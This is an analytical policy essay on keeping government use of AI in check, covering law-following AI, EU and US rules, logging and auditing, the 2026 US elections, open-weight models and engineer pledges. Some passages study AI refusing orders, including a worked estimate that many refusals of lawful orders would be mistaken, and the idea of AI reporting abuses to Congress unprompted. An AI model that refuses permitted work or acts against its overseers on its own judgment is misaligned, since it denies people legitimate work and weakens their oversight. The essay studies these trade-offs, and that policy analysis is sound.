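*Law-following AI* would refuse illegal orders, even from its legitimate user. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors developed the idea partly to preserve the check that officials provide by refusing such orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends it for government systems, but lists basic unsettled questions, including which laws the systems should follow and how they should judge whether an action would break one.

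A law-following AI system would have to recognise what an order really involves, find the relevant law, estimate the chance that obeying would be illegal, and refuse or consult a person if that chance is too high. Yoon's martial law is a fairly easy case, because the National Assembly's right to end it was clear. The system should have refused to help stop the vote, regardless of the military decree.

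Most law is less clear. Suppose that in March an AI system at the Pentagon had received the order to remove Claude. The order rested on two designations. One court later struck down one of them, and a divided second court upheld the other. However skilled it was at law, the system could not have known in advance whether the order was lawful.

Mistaken refusals would also be common. Suppose a system reviews 10,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful. If it refuses 90 percent of the unlawful orders and only 5 percent of the lawful ones, it blocks 90 orders correctly and 495 by mistake. About 85 percent of its refusals would be errors, which would give a minister a good excuse to switch it off. Lowering the refusal rate for lawful orders to 0.5 percent would reduce the mistaken refusals to about 50, but would probably also let more unlawful orders through.

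Someone must also have final authority over what the law means. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that guide the whole executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that administrations increasingly use them to protect legally doubtful actions. If the AI treated these opinions as final, the president's lawyers could override its refusal by writing a memo. If it waited for a court to rule on every dispute, the government could barely function. A reasonable compromise might be for the AI to accept the government's reading when a court could later undo the action, and to require a judge's approval when a court could not, as with shutting down a vote count.

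Law-following AI would help least against a ruler who changes the law first. Orbán's new constitution was formally valid, so a system that followed Hungarian law would have helped enforce his cardinal laws and force the judges to retire. Forethought suggests a more basic rule, that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that this is hard to assess. A system that blocked lawful amendments to protect the existing constitution could have defended Orbán's arrangements against Magyar. Law-following AI therefore offers real protection against self-coups but rather little against backsliding, which is the more common danger in democracies.

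No record exists of how well any of these safeguards work in practice. A legislature could require them by statute, but a later majority could repeal it. Tests of current models also show that many would follow the instructions they were given.

### The rules that exist now

The European Union has the most relevant binding law. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned several uses of AI, including these:

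- systems that infer a person's political opinions from biometric data such as their face
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated penalties
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their personality or profile
- live facial recognition by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally only with approval from a judge or independent authority

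A national parliament cannot repeal these bans alone, because changing an EU law requires agreement at the European level. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government under pressure can claim that many uses serve national security.

Within weeks, in March 2025, Orbán's majority in Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. This exposed another weak point in the AI Act, which bans only live identification for policing and applies lighter rules if officers check recordings afterwards. A huge crowd marched in Budapest that June anyway. The police later said they would not penalise those who took part, probably because of the crowd's size more than the Act.

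The United States relies more on rules the executive sets for itself. An executive order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forethought supports both requirements, and a strict version would help prevent a president from filling the government with AI that favours his party. But the president's officials decide what counts as neutral, and the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of AI. A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public might change it for everyone to satisfy those officials. The rule would limit presidents more effectively if Congress put it into law and let outsiders test whether the models treat rival parties alike.

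In April 2025, the White House budget office also told agencies to test AI and assess its effects before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. This guidance does not cover national security systems, and agencies can waive its requirements. Only a defence department directive covers autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. Forethought writes that no specific rules govern the military's use of general-purpose AI. A president could remove all these limits without a vote in Congress.

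Courts can still enforce older and broader rights. The California court relied on constitutional rights to free speech and due process. The government had already obeyed its temporary order for more than five months. Judges are more cautious in wartime. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, partly to avoid managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

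### Logs, auditors and whistleblowers

None of these rules can work if nobody outside the government knows how it uses AI. AI companies usually cannot tell how the government uses their systems. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. The version of Claude built for national security customers records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot act on them.

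Forethought wants Congress to require agencies to log everything they do with AI and keep the logs as federal records. Other AI systems would search the logs and report suspicious activity to a congressional committee or a special court like the one that reviews secret surveillance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would be equipped to inspect AI in national security agencies. Staff in those agencies would get clearer protection for taking concerns to Congress.

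AI is easier to oversee than people in one respect, because an AI agent can record every instruction it receives and every step it takes, while two officials can agree on something in private and leave no trace. But a record helps only if someone independent reads it. Montesinos kept thorough records, which did him no harm until his bookkeeper got a tape to his opponents. A log can also easily become a formality, as when American police enter vague reasons for their searches of Flock Safety's cameras.

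A complete log of officials' requests to AI systems could even help a ruler by showing which officials had asked whether an order was legal. Logs therefore offer protection only if the leader's own staff can't access them, which is hard to arrange inside the executive branch. The Trump administration's dismissal of inspectors general shows how vulnerable internal watchdogs are. The head of the Government Accountability Office is safer, with a fifteen-year term that a president cannot end alone, but a Congress friendly to the president could cut the office's funding.

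O'Keefe and colleagues raise the bolder possibility that designers could make government AI obey court orders and subpoenas automatically, or report abuses to Congress on its own. That would stop officials from stalling, but a forged court order could halt an agency, and a false alarm could expose a secret operation. Trying this first on routine benefits decisions would be much safer than starting with military systems.

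Legislatures and courts need their own AI to use any of this information. Otherwise a committee with a few dozen staff would face millions of machine-written records. Forethought suggests training lawmakers and judges, building custom tools for them, adding technical experts, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress closed in 1995. There is little evidence that such tools help, although the simulation based on Brazil's corruption audits is encouraging.

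### What the November elections changed

Forethought expected oversight to improve if the opposition took control of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to the Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026). About seven in ten voters in the AP's survey said Congress was not doing enough to check the president. The governing party could still lose a national election, whatever had happened to other restraints in Washington since 2025.

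The new Congress meets in January, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026), so Democrats do not yet run the committees that could hold hearings on government AI. When they do, they will be able to demand documents, question officials and reject the president's nominees. Passing laws will be harder because Trump can veto them, and Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that he has already reminded Democrats of his "total veto power". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

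The most promising route is probably the yearly defence and intelligence bills, which Forethought recommends because Congress has to pass them. A president who vetoes a defence bill to avoid keeping logs has to explain why the logs matter enough to block the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him with votes from his own party.

### Spreading AI among many hands

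Competition and wide access to AI could limit a ruler without anyone having to enforce a rule. If opposition parties, newspapers, courts and city governments can use AI about as good as the president's, the president gains less from it. Buying from several companies also helps a government detect secret loyalties in AI systems and keeps it from depending on one supplier.

The Anthropic dispute exposed a serious drawback of competition between AI companies. Competition stops one company from dominating the state, but it also makes it easy for the state to get around one company's refusal. Companies could agree on common restrictions, but competition law may forbid that, and it would also be dangerous for a few powerful companies to dictate terms to governments together. A law that applied the same limits to every supplier would avoid both problems.

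*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, are the most durable way to disperse AI, because a government can't recall copies that thousands of people already have. But the government can also download these models, retrain them to stop refusing requests, and use them without a supplier monitoring it. The strongest models also need data centres, which a state can find and seize much more easily than laptops.

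Wide access also creates security risks, because a model that helps a hospital find and repair weaknesses in its software could help a criminal exploit them. Anthropic briefed government agencies on Mythos, its powerful cybersecurity model, before releasing it to selected organisations for defensive work. Forethought also mentions a recent executive order that gives parts of the US government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Both arrangements have sensible security reasons, but they leave the executive better equipped than the people who are supposed to check it.

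O'Keefe and colleagues identify this trade-off between preventing misuse and avoiding concentrated power, but do not resolve it. One partial answer would be to give the other branches early access too. If a model is too dangerous for general release, the intelligence committees, the courts' technical staff and the Government Accountability Office could get access on the same day as the executive. That would add perhaps a few hundred vetted users, which raises the risk of misuse far less than publication would.

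### Journalists, private messages and AI staff

Citizens have other protections that don't depend on the government's cooperation. The most valuable is probably still an independent news outlet that many people can receive. Access to NTV reduced the Russian government's vote, and Channel N helped bring down Montesinos. A ruler can remove that protection by buying off owners, withholding advertising or refusing licences, as happened in Hungary and Russia, but this takes time and attracts attention.

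*Provenance tools* help people check where a picture or recording came from. A camera or editing program attaches a digital signature to the file, and anyone can then check whether the file has changed. This would help rebut a politician's claim that AI had made a genuine recording. But the signature cannot show that a scene was not staged, and many genuine files will never have one. A signature might also identify the person who made the recording, so a source like Montesinos's bookkeeper could have good reason to remove it.

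Encrypted messaging makes it harder for a government to discover a protest while people are still planning it. Forethought points out that the same tools can hide a conspiracy to seize power. A state can still block an app, or seize one participant's phone and read everything on it.

The engineers who build AI systems have unusual influence for now because companies compete hard to employ them. Forethought suggests that they organise across companies and individually pledge not to work on certain uses. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945 and which supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google began something similar by filing a brief in support of Anthropic, their competitor, but the brief did not stop OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Engineers will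 lose influence if AI takes over more of their work, so a pledge would have more effect now than in five years.

### Which limits survive a leader with a majority

A leader with a legislative majority can remove some of these limits in an afternoon but can hardly remove others. The ranking below, from most to least durable, assumes an ordinary majority and involves a good deal of judgement.

| Limit | How the leader could remove it | What has to exist beforehand |
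|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models already in circulation | Only by punishing users or controlling computers | Published models good enough to be useful |
| EU bans | By invoking national security, or by not enforcing them | EU membership and courts willing to apply the bans |
| Independent media and private messaging | By buying, fining or blocking them one at a time | Several owners and income that does not come from the state |
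| A statute requiring law-following AI | By repealing it or changing what is lawful | Outside tests, and suppliers able to meet them |
| Logs, auditors and whistleblower channels | By replacing those in charge or cutting their budgets | Records held outside the executive |
| Company contracts and staff pledges | By changing supplier, or threatening the company | Companies rich enough to refuse, and courts to protect them |
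| Executive orders and departmental directives | By signing a new one | Nothing, which is why they are so weak |

Open-weight models rank as the most durable limit because nobody can recall them, but a free chatbot will not stop a minister from misusing a tax office. Auditors with full logs might well stop him, but they are much easier to remove. Fragile limits can still be worth having, because a leader who abolishes an audit office has to do it in public, months or years before benefiting from it.

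Nearly every safeguard in the table also depends on courts that the leader does not control. An ordinary majority is usually not enough to replace a constitutional court, but Orbán's two-thirds majority let him pack Hungary's. With a majority that large, the safeguards in the middle of the table fail, leaving only the EU, the copies of models that people already have, and any news outlets that are still independent.

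Some limits can wait until there is a threat. Engineers can sign a pledge in a week, and a company can refuse a contract the day it arrives. But courts with protected judges, newspapers with their own income and an audit office that can read machine records take years to build, and a ruler who already feels threatened by them will not help. Logging what AI systems do is the most urgent, because it is easy to include when a ministry first installs them. Once the ministry relies on unlogged systems, logging can begin only if the leader who benefits from them agrees.
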